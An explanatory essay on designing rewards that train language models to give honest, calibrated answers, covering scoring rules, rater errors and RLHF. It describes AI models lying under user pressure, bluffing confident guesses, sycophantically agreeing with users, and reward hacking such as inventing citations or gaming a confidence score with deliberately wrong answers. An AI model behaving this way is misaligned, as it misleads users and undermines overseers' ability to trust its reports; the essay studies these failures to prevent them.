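# Rewarding AI models for honest answers: reward designs and how well they hold up

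## What a reward for honest answers is, and how it can go wrong

Developers shape a language model's answers in a late stage of development called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward for honest answers is a score that goes up when an answer looks honest or true and down when it does not. Developers have reason to want such a reward because people use language models to find things out. It is an open question whether the reward produces honest models or only models whose answers look honest to the grader.

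### Truth, honesty and confidence

The capital of Australia is Canberra, though many people would say Sydney. A model that picked up this mistake from its training text and answers "Sydney" is wrong, but it is saying what it believes. A second model answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally but "Sydney" when a user keeps insisting on Sydney, so it denies what it knows to be true. A third model has no settled view and would answer "Canberra" on perhaps four tries in ten, yet it says "Canberra, I'm 95% sure". Its answer happens to be right, but its confidence is far too high.

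A truthful answer is correct about the world, while an honest answer matches what the model believes, including how sure it is. In *Truthful AI* (2021), a truthful system states something only if it is true, an honest system states something only if it believes it, and an "undeluded" system believes something only if it is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a truthful system need not be honest. For example, a model could believe that Sydney is Australia's capital and still answer "Canberra" because training rewarded that answer. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything also passes all three tests, so a developer has to reward useful answers as well and decide what reward abstention (declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know") should get.

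How to fix a false answer depends on its cause. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model reports a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it misreports a correct one. Better training data would help a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital, but not one that gives a wrong answer because a user insists on it.

All of this depends on what a model believes, which nobody can read directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a belief by behaviour, as whatever a model answers consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. The benchmark first gives the model a prompt with a reason to lie about some fact, then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms. Comparing the neutral answer with the truth measures accuracy, and comparing the pressured answer with the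 neutral one measures honesty. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to raw capability, so the negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule about large models. It does show that a test of truthfulness can't be used as a test of honesty.

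Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared models' answers with the readings of probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Probes tend to be more accurate than the answers, and some earlier researchers had concluded from this that the models were lying. Liu and colleagues found that in many cases the probes did better because they handled uncertain questions better, not because they gave a larger share of confident correct answers. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) offers a compatible guess, that a model's wrong answers to general-knowledge questions are more likely to be made up than to reflect false beliefs it has learned. If that is right, confident guessing is a more common problem than lying, at least among models of that period and in ordinary use.

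A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88%, with 79% of answers correct. Most of the models were underconfident on easy tests. The overconfidence was concentrated in hard tests, such as guessing a stranger's age at death to within a year, where the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right but were right 9.6% of the time. Models built to reason at length before answering did much better on these lifespan questions than plain chat models, so poor calibration does not appear to be inherent in the technology.

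A badly calibrated model can still be honest. If its internal confidence is 95% and it writes "95%", it has reported that confidence correctly, even if it is right only half the time. A model that writes "95%" when its internal confidence is 40% has misreported. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls the match between expressed and internal confidence "faithful" calibration, to separate it from ordinary calibration, and *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction between self-knowledge and self-expression. A developer who wants users to be able to rely on "I'm 80% sure" needs the model to report its internal confidence correctly and that confidence to match how often the model is right.

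### One round of training

A round of reinforcement learning starts with a prompt, such as the question about Australia. The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward, gives each answer a number. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights. An answer becomes more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, while one that scored as expected leaves the model unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training repeats this over many prompts.

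Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes eight answers. Two are "Canberra", five are "Sydney" and one is "I'm not sure". The grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The two "Canberra" answers score above the average of 0.25 and the other six score below it, so the training update makes both "Sydney" and "I'm not sure" less likely. The update is the same whether or not the model believed what it wrote.

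GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes this comparison. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives +1.73 to each "Canberra" and −0.58 to each other answer. When every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the differences are zero, and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model learns nothing from the grades.

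Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is meant to limit how far the model exploits flaws in its grader. Some researchers leave it out to encourage exploration. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, omits it when training on mathematics with correctness as the only reward.

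### Where the grade comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), grades are based on the judgments of human raters. People are too slow to score every answer that training generates, so they compare a limited number, usually in pairs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use it to do the grading. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) state in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that training uses an estimate of the true reward because the true reward is unavailable, and that pairwise comparison is a very limited form of the feedback people could give.

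Some questions can be graded more directly. If the developer already has the correct answer, a program can compare the model's output with it and award 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *FIPO* (2026). For other tasks, a checker can test the output without a known answer, for instance by running submitted code or verifying each step of a formal proof. Training on either kind of grade is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert dates to his own group's work in autumn 2024. Fatigue and flattery do not affect these graders. But they work only when someone already knows the answer or a machine can check it, which excludes much of what people ask a model, including what it thinks of their business plan and how sure it is.

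For the rest, a developer can have another language model grade the answers, often against a written list of criteria. This is cheap and scales well, but the grader makes mistakes of its own. Ren and colleagues' automated pipeline for detecting lies relies on the same kind of grader, though they use it for measurement rather than as a training reward. When the team labelled 150 examples by hand, the pipeline agreed with them on 86.4%. A reward with that accuracy would misjudge about one answer in seven.

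### What the grader can see

A grader can reward only what it perceives. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as grasping.

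In another experiment that Casper and colleagues report, people who checked machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also use a small calculation to show how comparisons can mislead when raters notice an answer's value only some of the time. Suppose one kind of answer is worth 1 to a rater, who always notices, and another is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. The second kind scores 4 on average but loses 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that learns from comparisons will favour the first. A careful caveat that helps only readers who understand why it is there could lose out in this way.

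Honesty is hard to grade because it depends on whether an answer matches what the model believes, and the grader sees only the answer. A developer who tries to reward honesty therefore ends up rewarding answers that the grader judges honest or, more often, answers that the grader judges true. Neither substitute is safe. *Truthful AI* notes that nobody has full knowledge of what is true, so any mechanism for deciding it will make errors. It also describes how a model could meet a demand for honesty and still satisfy a mistaken grader, by coming to believe the falsehood. If the raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that adopts their belief can honestly give the wrong answer and earn a high reward.

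### Grading errors and reward hacking

Raters' errors can be random or systematic. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button on one comparison in twenty, regardless of the answers, makes random errors. Over a thousand comparisons about Australia's capital, "Canberra" still beats "Sydney" about 950 times, and the reward model learns to favor the correct answer. If the raters themselves believe the capital is Sydney and don't look it up, their error is systematic, meaning that it recurs in the same direction on the same kind of answer. Training on a thousand of their comparisons then makes the reward model favor the wrong answer more firmly than training on ten would.

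The two are hard to tell apart in real data. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from three early RLHF projects, among raters and between raters and researchers, and they range from 63% to 77%. These rates leave plenty of room for error, but careless clicks lower agreement and shared misconceptions raise it, so we can't tell from the rates how much of the error is systematic. A fair amount probably is, because raters share misconceptions and can approve of wrong answers that sound confident.

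Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. For example, if the correct answers in the comparisons cited sources more often, the reward model might learn to favour citations. The model being trained may then begin to attach invented citations to whatever it says, which raises its scores but not its accuracy. This can happen even if the raters made no mistakes, because a reward model can draw the wrong generalisation from correctly labelled examples. In the crudest cases, models drifted into nonsensical text, which Casper and colleagues say was common in training without a KL penalty.

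A developer can measure a grader's error rate on a fixed set of answers before training starts, but reward hacking appears only during training, as the model changes which answers the grader scores. A grader may err on only 2% of ordinary answers, but if those errors favour a recognisable style, training can move the model towards that style until the grader misjudges most of its answers. In a set of test environments that Casper and colleagues cite, reward hacking became more likely as the learning system became more capable.

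### Three questions and the evidence for them

A reward for honest answers needs a simple scoring rule under which honesty scores highest. Giving one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else fails because it rewards lucky guesses and scores "I'm not sure" the same as an error. The usual candidates are proper scoring rules, under which a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The remaining questions are whether a good rule still works with a fallible grader and a strong learner, and whether collecting more grades can correct the grader's mistakes.

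Theory can settle the first question, given its assumptions, by proving that honesty maximises the expected score under a certain rule, or that a certain kind of error does not shrink as the data grow. Such proofs don't show whether raters behave as the assumptions require, or whether training finds the best-scoring behaviour rather than stopping at something easier to learn.

In a controlled experiment, researchers change the reward, hold the rest of the training fixed, and see what the model does. They can use questions whose answers they know, hide those answers from the grader, and count how often the model takes advantage of what the grader doesn't know. These experiments give the best evidence about cause and effect. But developers least need a human judge for questions with known answers, so the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

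Released models show what happens at full scale, with commercial pressures and real users. But they go through several stages of training, and outsiders seldom know what any stage rewarded, so it is hard to trace a behavior to a particular reward. The standard example is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that models showed this tendency before any training on human feedback and that RLHF sometimes amplified it, but that it was unclear how much of the sycophancy in finished models RLHF had caused.

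## Theory: scoring rules under which honesty pays best

This section assumes that the grader never misgrades an answer, and the next section drops that assumption. Even with perfect grading, the wrong scoring rule will train a model to bluff, and the most common rule does this.

### Right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about which answer is correct. They call the proof trivial, since some answer always has a better-than-zero chance of earning the point.

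One of their examples is a stranger's birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date that wasn't in its training text. But a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Such cases are common. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to imitate that text to make up at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Web search reduces the number of questions the model is unsure about, but when the search fails, guessing still scores better on average.

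More broadly, they argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. A developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests is tuning it to guess, so they expect little from adding a few special tests for made-up answers. This argument rests on incentives, and the paper has no training experiment measuring how much of the guessing in released models comes from the grading.

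The blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gives results for two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses even a twentieth of a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. If each wrong answer loses a full point, o4-mini averages −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04, so both would have done better by abstaining on every question and scoring zero.

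### Charging for mistakes

Examiners have long known the remedy. Earlier versions of the American SAT took marks off for wrong answers, and so have several Indian entrance exams. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer cost λ, and an abstention earn 0. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The result goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the cut-off Chow's threshold in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

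With λ = 1, the threshold is one half. A model that is 40% sure of "Canberra" would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 by answering, so it should abstain, while at 60% it would average +0.2 and should answer. With λ = 3, the threshold rises to three quarters. Answering at 60% confidence now averages 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% sure.

The best policy depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the three rewards. Adding 3 to each of the rewards 1, −3 and 0 and then dividing by 4 gives 1 for right, 0 for wrong and 0.75 for "I don't know", with the same threshold. A penalty for errors is therefore equivalent to partial credit for abstaining. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, rescale the rewards to avoid very large penalties. A threshold of 99% requires a penalty of 99 points,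 and a few such penalties can outweigh everything else in a round of training. Multiplying every reward by one minus the threshold keeps the penalty from exceeding 1 without changing the best policy.

A model that followed Chow's rule perfectly would answer only questions on which its chance of being right was above the threshold, so the share of right answers among them would be above it too. He et al. note that this describes ideal behaviour and guarantees nothing about a trained model. Che et al. prove that, under certain conditions, training by small steps drifts towards refusing everything, a problem discussed in the later section on experiments with abstention.

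Kalai and colleagues propose to run the rule backwards and in the open. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t, sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), and writes both into the question, so the model reads that it should answer only if it is more than, say, 90% sure, because a mistake will cost 9 points. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% case, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

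The question should state the penalty because developers are unlikely to agree on a hidden one. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. A hidden penalty also leaves no single best model, unless one is always right, because a bold model scores higher when the penalty is low and a cautious one when it is high. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by varying t and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

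### Paying for an honest number

An abstention rule shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer. To find out how confident the model is, a developer asks it to state its confidence with its answer and scores both.

One obvious rule for scoring a model's stated confidence rewards exaggeration. The rule counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and penalizes the model by the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome. If a model is 70% sure and says 70%, it loses 0.3 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.42. If it says 100% instead, it loses nothing when right and 1 when wrong, for an average loss of only 0.3.

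A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on verifying weather forecasts, gets there by squaring the distance. Write r for the stated confidence and p for the chance that the answer is right. With chance p the model loses (1 − r)², and otherwise it loses r², so its expected score is

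−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), is the same whatever the model reports. The squared term is zero when r = p and worsens the expected score for any other report, so the best report is p.

The model from the previous section would say "Canberra" on four tries in ten and claims to be 95% sure. If its chance of being right is 40%, saying "95%" scores −(0.55)² − 0.24, or about −0.54, on average. Saying "40%" scores −0.24, and saying "50%" scores −0.25, only a hundredth of a point worse. The Brier score penalizes large exaggerations heavily but small ones very little, so it gives a model little incentive to get the last few percentage points right.

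The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The model receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, which is ln r if the answer is right and ln(1 − r) if it is wrong. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for confident mistakes. A model that reports 99% confidence and is wrong scores −0.98 under Brier and −4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.99%, the Brier score only falls to −0.9998, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to −9.2. This sensitivity is useful if someone will act on the difference between one error in a hundred and one in ten thousand. However, a single wrong answer at 100% scores minus infinity, so training with the logarithmic score requires a cap.

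Many other rules are proper, and they all have the same best report. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five as training rewards for forecasting, including two from the Beta family, whose parameters set which part of the probability range the rule weights most. It points out that such differences can change what a model learns in a training run of limited length. Properness determines which report is best, but it does little to determine how strongly the reward pushes a model towards that report from wherever it starts.

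It also matters whether p is the probability the model believes or the rate at which it is actually right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, says that a proper rule encourages people to report their true beliefs, because those beliefs are their best approximation to the true probability. This describes someone who tries to maximise their own expected score, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model by the scores it actually receives. A model that is 95% confident internally but right only half the time gets the highest average reward by writing "50%", which isn't honest unless its internal confidence also falls. Honest reports therefore earn the best average score only if the model's beliefs are well calibrated.

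### Why a proper score needs a reward for being right

The Brier score rewards knowledge when someone else fixes the question, as with "will it rain tomorrow?". An honest forecaster who gives the event a probability of p loses p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. A language model, however, chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. It can write "The capital of Australia is Paris. Confidence: 0%" and get a perfect score. The rule rewards a model for predicting whether its answer is right, which is easiest when it gives an answer that is certainly wrong.

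Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that earlier attempts to train models on a confidence score alone are open to this trick. Their remedy is to add the old right-or-wrong point:

reward = c − (r − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They prove that under this rule, the best confidence to state for any given answer is the true chance of being right, since the added point doesn't depend on r. They also prove that among answers with honestly stated confidence, the best one to give is the one most likely to be right. An honest report earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so "Paris" at 0% now earns 0, "Canberra" at 40% earns 0.16, and an answer at 90% earns 0.81.

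Honest answers score best only if the reward for correctness is large enough relative to the penalty. If the developer gave only half a point for correctness, honest answers would score p² − p/2 on average, and any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right would again lose to deliberate nonsense. The logarithmic score has the same problem even with a full point for correctness. A model that is honestly 50% sure would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and its best answer would need about a 65% chance of being right to beat the deliberately wrong "Paris" at 0% confidence. A bigger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty always outweighs the reward when an answer is unlikely enough. Damani and colleagues therefore restrict their result to proper scores with a bounded range and a correctness reward large enough to cover that range.

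This reward is closely related to Chow's rule. Imagine users who differ in how sure they want a model to be before it answers, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model states one confidence r, and a program shows its answer to users whose threshold is below r and "I don't know" to the others. Suppose Chow's rule is scaled so that, for a user with threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and "I don't know" scores 0. Averaged over all users, a right answer then scores r − r²/2 and a wrong one −r²/2, exactly half of what Damani and colleagues' formula gives. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this kind of averaging yields a strictly proper rule for any spread of thresholds that leaves no gaps. It also considers a spread that stresses the two extremes, users who always want a guess and users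 who will accept almost no risk. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a converse, that every reward it classes as safe from gaming through misstated confidence is, apart from constant offsets, a weighted average of this kind. A developer who picks a proper rule therefore also picks, knowingly or not, which users' tolerance for error counts most.

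### How simple this is

A reward for honesty can be simpler than one might have expected. The formula fits on one line, and the proof that honesty maximises it takes a few more. But every rule so far depends on whether the answer was right, which the developer has to determine separately.

Damani and colleagues could label answers as correct or incorrect because they trained on questions with stored answers. For one dataset, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the stored text exactly, so "Canberra, in the ACT" could be marked wrong if the stored answer was "Canberra". For mathematics, they used a program that checks whether two expressions are equivalent. Kalai and colleagues warn that language-model graders, the usual fallback, may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. Even a proper scoring rule depends on accurate labels, because it rewards a model for predicting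 how its answer will be labeled, whether or not the label is right.

Some answers have no single label even when the grader knows all the facts. Kalai and colleagues' formalism treats a biography as one answer and counts it as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they acknowledge that it would be more natural to count degrees of error. Suppose a model could write twenty independent statements about someone's life and is 95% sure of each. The chance that all twenty are right is about 36%, so with λ = 1 the model should refuse to write anything, even though each statement would be well worth making on its own. Scoring each statement separately fixes this but rewards padding, because every safe triviality ("he was born in a town") adds almost a full point. To prevent padding, someone has to decide which statements matter and by how much, which the scoring rule doesn't specify.

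A single confidence figure also omits information. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that gives Sydney a 55% chance of being Australia's capital and Canberra 40% maximizes its expected reward by answering "Sydney, 55%", so the user doesn't learn that the model considered Canberra almost as likely. They mention scoring a full distribution over possible answers instead, but consider it generally impractical when there are very many possible answers.

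Right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date that is off by a day gets the same score as one that is off by a century. If a user asks about phones, an answer about mobile phones may be right or wrong depending on whether the user meant landlines, and neither the model nor the grader has that information. People also express doubt in ways that none of these rules score directly, such as leaving out a detail, asking what the other person meant, or saying "sometime in autumn" instead of guessing "September 30". Kalai and colleagues list most of these limits and defend their three categories as a practical improvement on two. That seems fair for short factual questions, where the theory is also strongest.

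The theory is weakest where no label exists. Forecasts get a label once the event has or hasn't happened, but no stored answer shows whether a model changed its mind because of a user's argument or because the user was annoyed. Honesty matters a great deal on such questions about the model's own workings, yet c in the formula has no value for them. A developer can train on the questions that have labels and hope that the habit carries over. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will, because a model that reports its confidence faithfully on quiz questions and flatters the user about everything else still earns the maximum reward.

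## Theory: which rater errors average out and which do not

Real graders mislabel some answers. Some of these mistakes cancel out once developers have collected enough grades, and the mathematics of voting is the easiest way to see which ones.

### Majority votes

Suppose several raters judge whether an answer is right, each is correct 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of 5 raters is then correct about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts that Condorcet used the theorem to argue that wider participation leads to better decisions. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the majority's accuracy keeps rising toward 100% as the panel grows.

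Adding raters on a yes-or-no question makes the majority more likely to be wrong if each rater is correct less than half the time. If each is correct 40% of the time, a majority of 5 is correct about 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Careless raters who simply guessed would be correct 50% of the time, so something pulls these raters towards the wrong answer, such as a common belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

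The theorem therefore applies only if raters are better than chance on the question at hand. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that this convergence on the truth is very unlikely without prior knowledge of the voters, but becomes likely if votes are weighted in line with voters' competence. To set such weights, a developer needs some evidence of raters' competence, such as their accuracy on questions with known answers.

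### Errors that raters share

Raters can also be better than chance on average and still make the same mistakes as one another. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error and ρ the correlation between any two raters' errors on the same answer. The average error of n raters then has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays at ρσ². If ρ is 0.2, ten raters reduce the variance to 28% of a single rater's and a hundred reduce it to 20.8%, but it never falls below 20%. Statisticians often express this as an effective number of raters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent raters who would give the same variance. With ρ = 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones and a hundred to about 4.8, and the effective number never exceeds 5.

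A correlation of 0.2 can easily come from a few popular misconceptions. Suppose each rater is right 72.5% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 22.5% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a misconception is common. The raters still average 60%, as before, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.2. A majority vote of 101 raters gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong. Its accuracy is therefore about 75%, not 98%, and adding more raters won't raise it.

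Many developers use panels of language models as graders, and these models' errors are at least this correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten AI judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, chose the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time on the same kind of test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

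The effective number measures how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, not how accurate it is. Hossain and colleagues found that those three frontier judges had an effective number of only 1.4, yet their majority vote was 93.3% accurate. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open models had an effective number of 3.8 but was only 91.5% accurate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli also estimates that ten human raters would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent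 raters on these tasks. That comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because the majority label of 100 human annotators was treated as correct, even if it reflected a misconception that most of them shared.

Agreement among raters is therefore a poor guide to whether their errors have cancelled out. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers would disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A developer who discards every question on which raters disagree would lose many correct labels and keep any misconceptions that all the raters share.

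### Scoring confidence against wrong labels

Wrong labels change which stated confidence earns the most. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, α the rate at which the grader rejects right answers, and β the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The grader then accepts the answer with probability

q(1 − α) + (1 − q)β.

The best report under the Brier score is now this probability rather than q. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of right answers (α = 0.05) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (β = 0.3). For an answer with an even chance of being right, the best report is 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625. Collecting more grades makes the estimate of this figure more precise but doesn't move it toward 0.5. With the same grader, the best report is 0.3 for an answer that is certainly wrong and 0.95 for one that is certainly right.

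Such a grader also undermines the penalty for wrong answers. A one-point penalty is supposed to make a model answer only when it is more than 50% sure, but with these error rates, answering raises its expected score once it is more than about 31% sure. If the developer sets the penalty at a third of a point, which should require 25% confidence, answering always raises the expected score, because even an answer the model knows is wrong has a 30% chance of earning the point.

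Errors that favour neither label distort confidence too. If the grader flips one label in ten at random, whether the answer is right or wrong, the best confidence to report for an answer with a 90% chance of being right is 82%. Labelling more answers doesn't help, because every new label has the same chance of being wrong. But if five independent raters label each answer and each errs 10% of the time, their majority errs less than 1% of the time, and the best confidence to report returns to almost 90%.

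Rater errors distort the ranking of answers less than the confidence figures. As long as α and β are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, a more probable answer still has a better chance of acceptance, so the model's best strategy is still to give its most probable answer. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves a similar result for classifiers. Under a simple kind of label noise and with unlimited data, training with a strictly proper score preserves accuracy but doesn't recover the true probabilities. The paper warns that a developer who checks only accuracy can therefore mistake an unreliable model for a robust one.

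A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a substitute reward that is right on average in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They subtract β from the label and divide by 1 − α − β. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, an accepted answer counts as 1.08 and a rejected one as −0.46. A right answer, which the grader accepts 95% of the time, then averages 1, and a wrong answer averages 0. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) does the same for proper scores, with versions that rank reports as the original score would with true labels. These corrections make individual rewards noisier, especially when α + β is close to 1. Cai and colleagues also offer a variant that needs only the rate of wrongly rejected answers and was more stable in their tests under heavy noise.

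Correction fails when the error rate depends on how the answer is written. Suppose the model can give a plain answer with a 40% chance of being right or a confident, decorated one with a 30% chance. The grader accepts right answers 95% of the time in either style, but it accepts wrong answers 30% of the time when they are plain and 60% of the time when they are decorated. It therefore accepts the plain answer with probability 0.56 and the decorated one with probability 0.705. A correction that uses the 30% error rate for both styles estimates that the decorated answer has a 62% chance of being right, more than double the actual 30%, so the model still earns more reward by decorating.

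Majority labels are also risky when a question is ambiguous. If informed people split 60 to 40 over whether a statement is correct, a large panel will almost always label it correct, and a model trained on those labels will learn to report near certainty. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), such training converges on the wrong quantity as the data grow. The raters made no mistakes, but the developer lost the information about their disagreement by reducing their answers to a single label.

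### Comparisons and a bias towards agreement

Developers commonly interpret the pairwise choices of RLHF raters with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means A wins 73% of the time. The reward model learns the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

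Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answer agrees and the other corrects the user. On merit alone, the agreeing answer should score 0.5 lower and win 38% of comparisons. But raters also like agreement for its own sake, which adds 0.8 to the score of any agreeing answer. The agreeing answer therefore wins 57% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.3 higher. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.2, so the reward model might still score the correction higher by chance. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02, and the reward model almost certainly scores the wrong answer higher.

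Reinforcement learning can turn this small preference into a large change in behaviour. Let κ be the strength of the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of one answer against another equal their starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/κ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. A model that began by agreeing and correcting equally often would agree 57% of the time under a strong penalty of κ = 1, 95% at κ = 0.1, and 99.8% at κ = 0.05. With the correct gap of −0.5, it would agree less than 1% of the time at κ = 0.1.

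Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so their result is not caused by having too few grades. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common on a prompt exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(reward/κ) among the answers the model gave before training. When the KL penalty is strong, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the sign of that difference depends only on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

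That average can mislead. Suppose a correction competes with ten equally common agreeing answers. Nine of them beat it 55% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 2% of the time. The tenth answer loses so heavily that the average gap is about −0.2, which favours correcting. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, training with a very strong penalty (κ = 10) lowers agreement very slightly. At κ = 0.1, however, the absurd answer has disappeared and the other nine have become more common, so the model agrees about 87% of the time. A developer who tested for sycophancy early in training would have seen it fall, even though it eventually rises.

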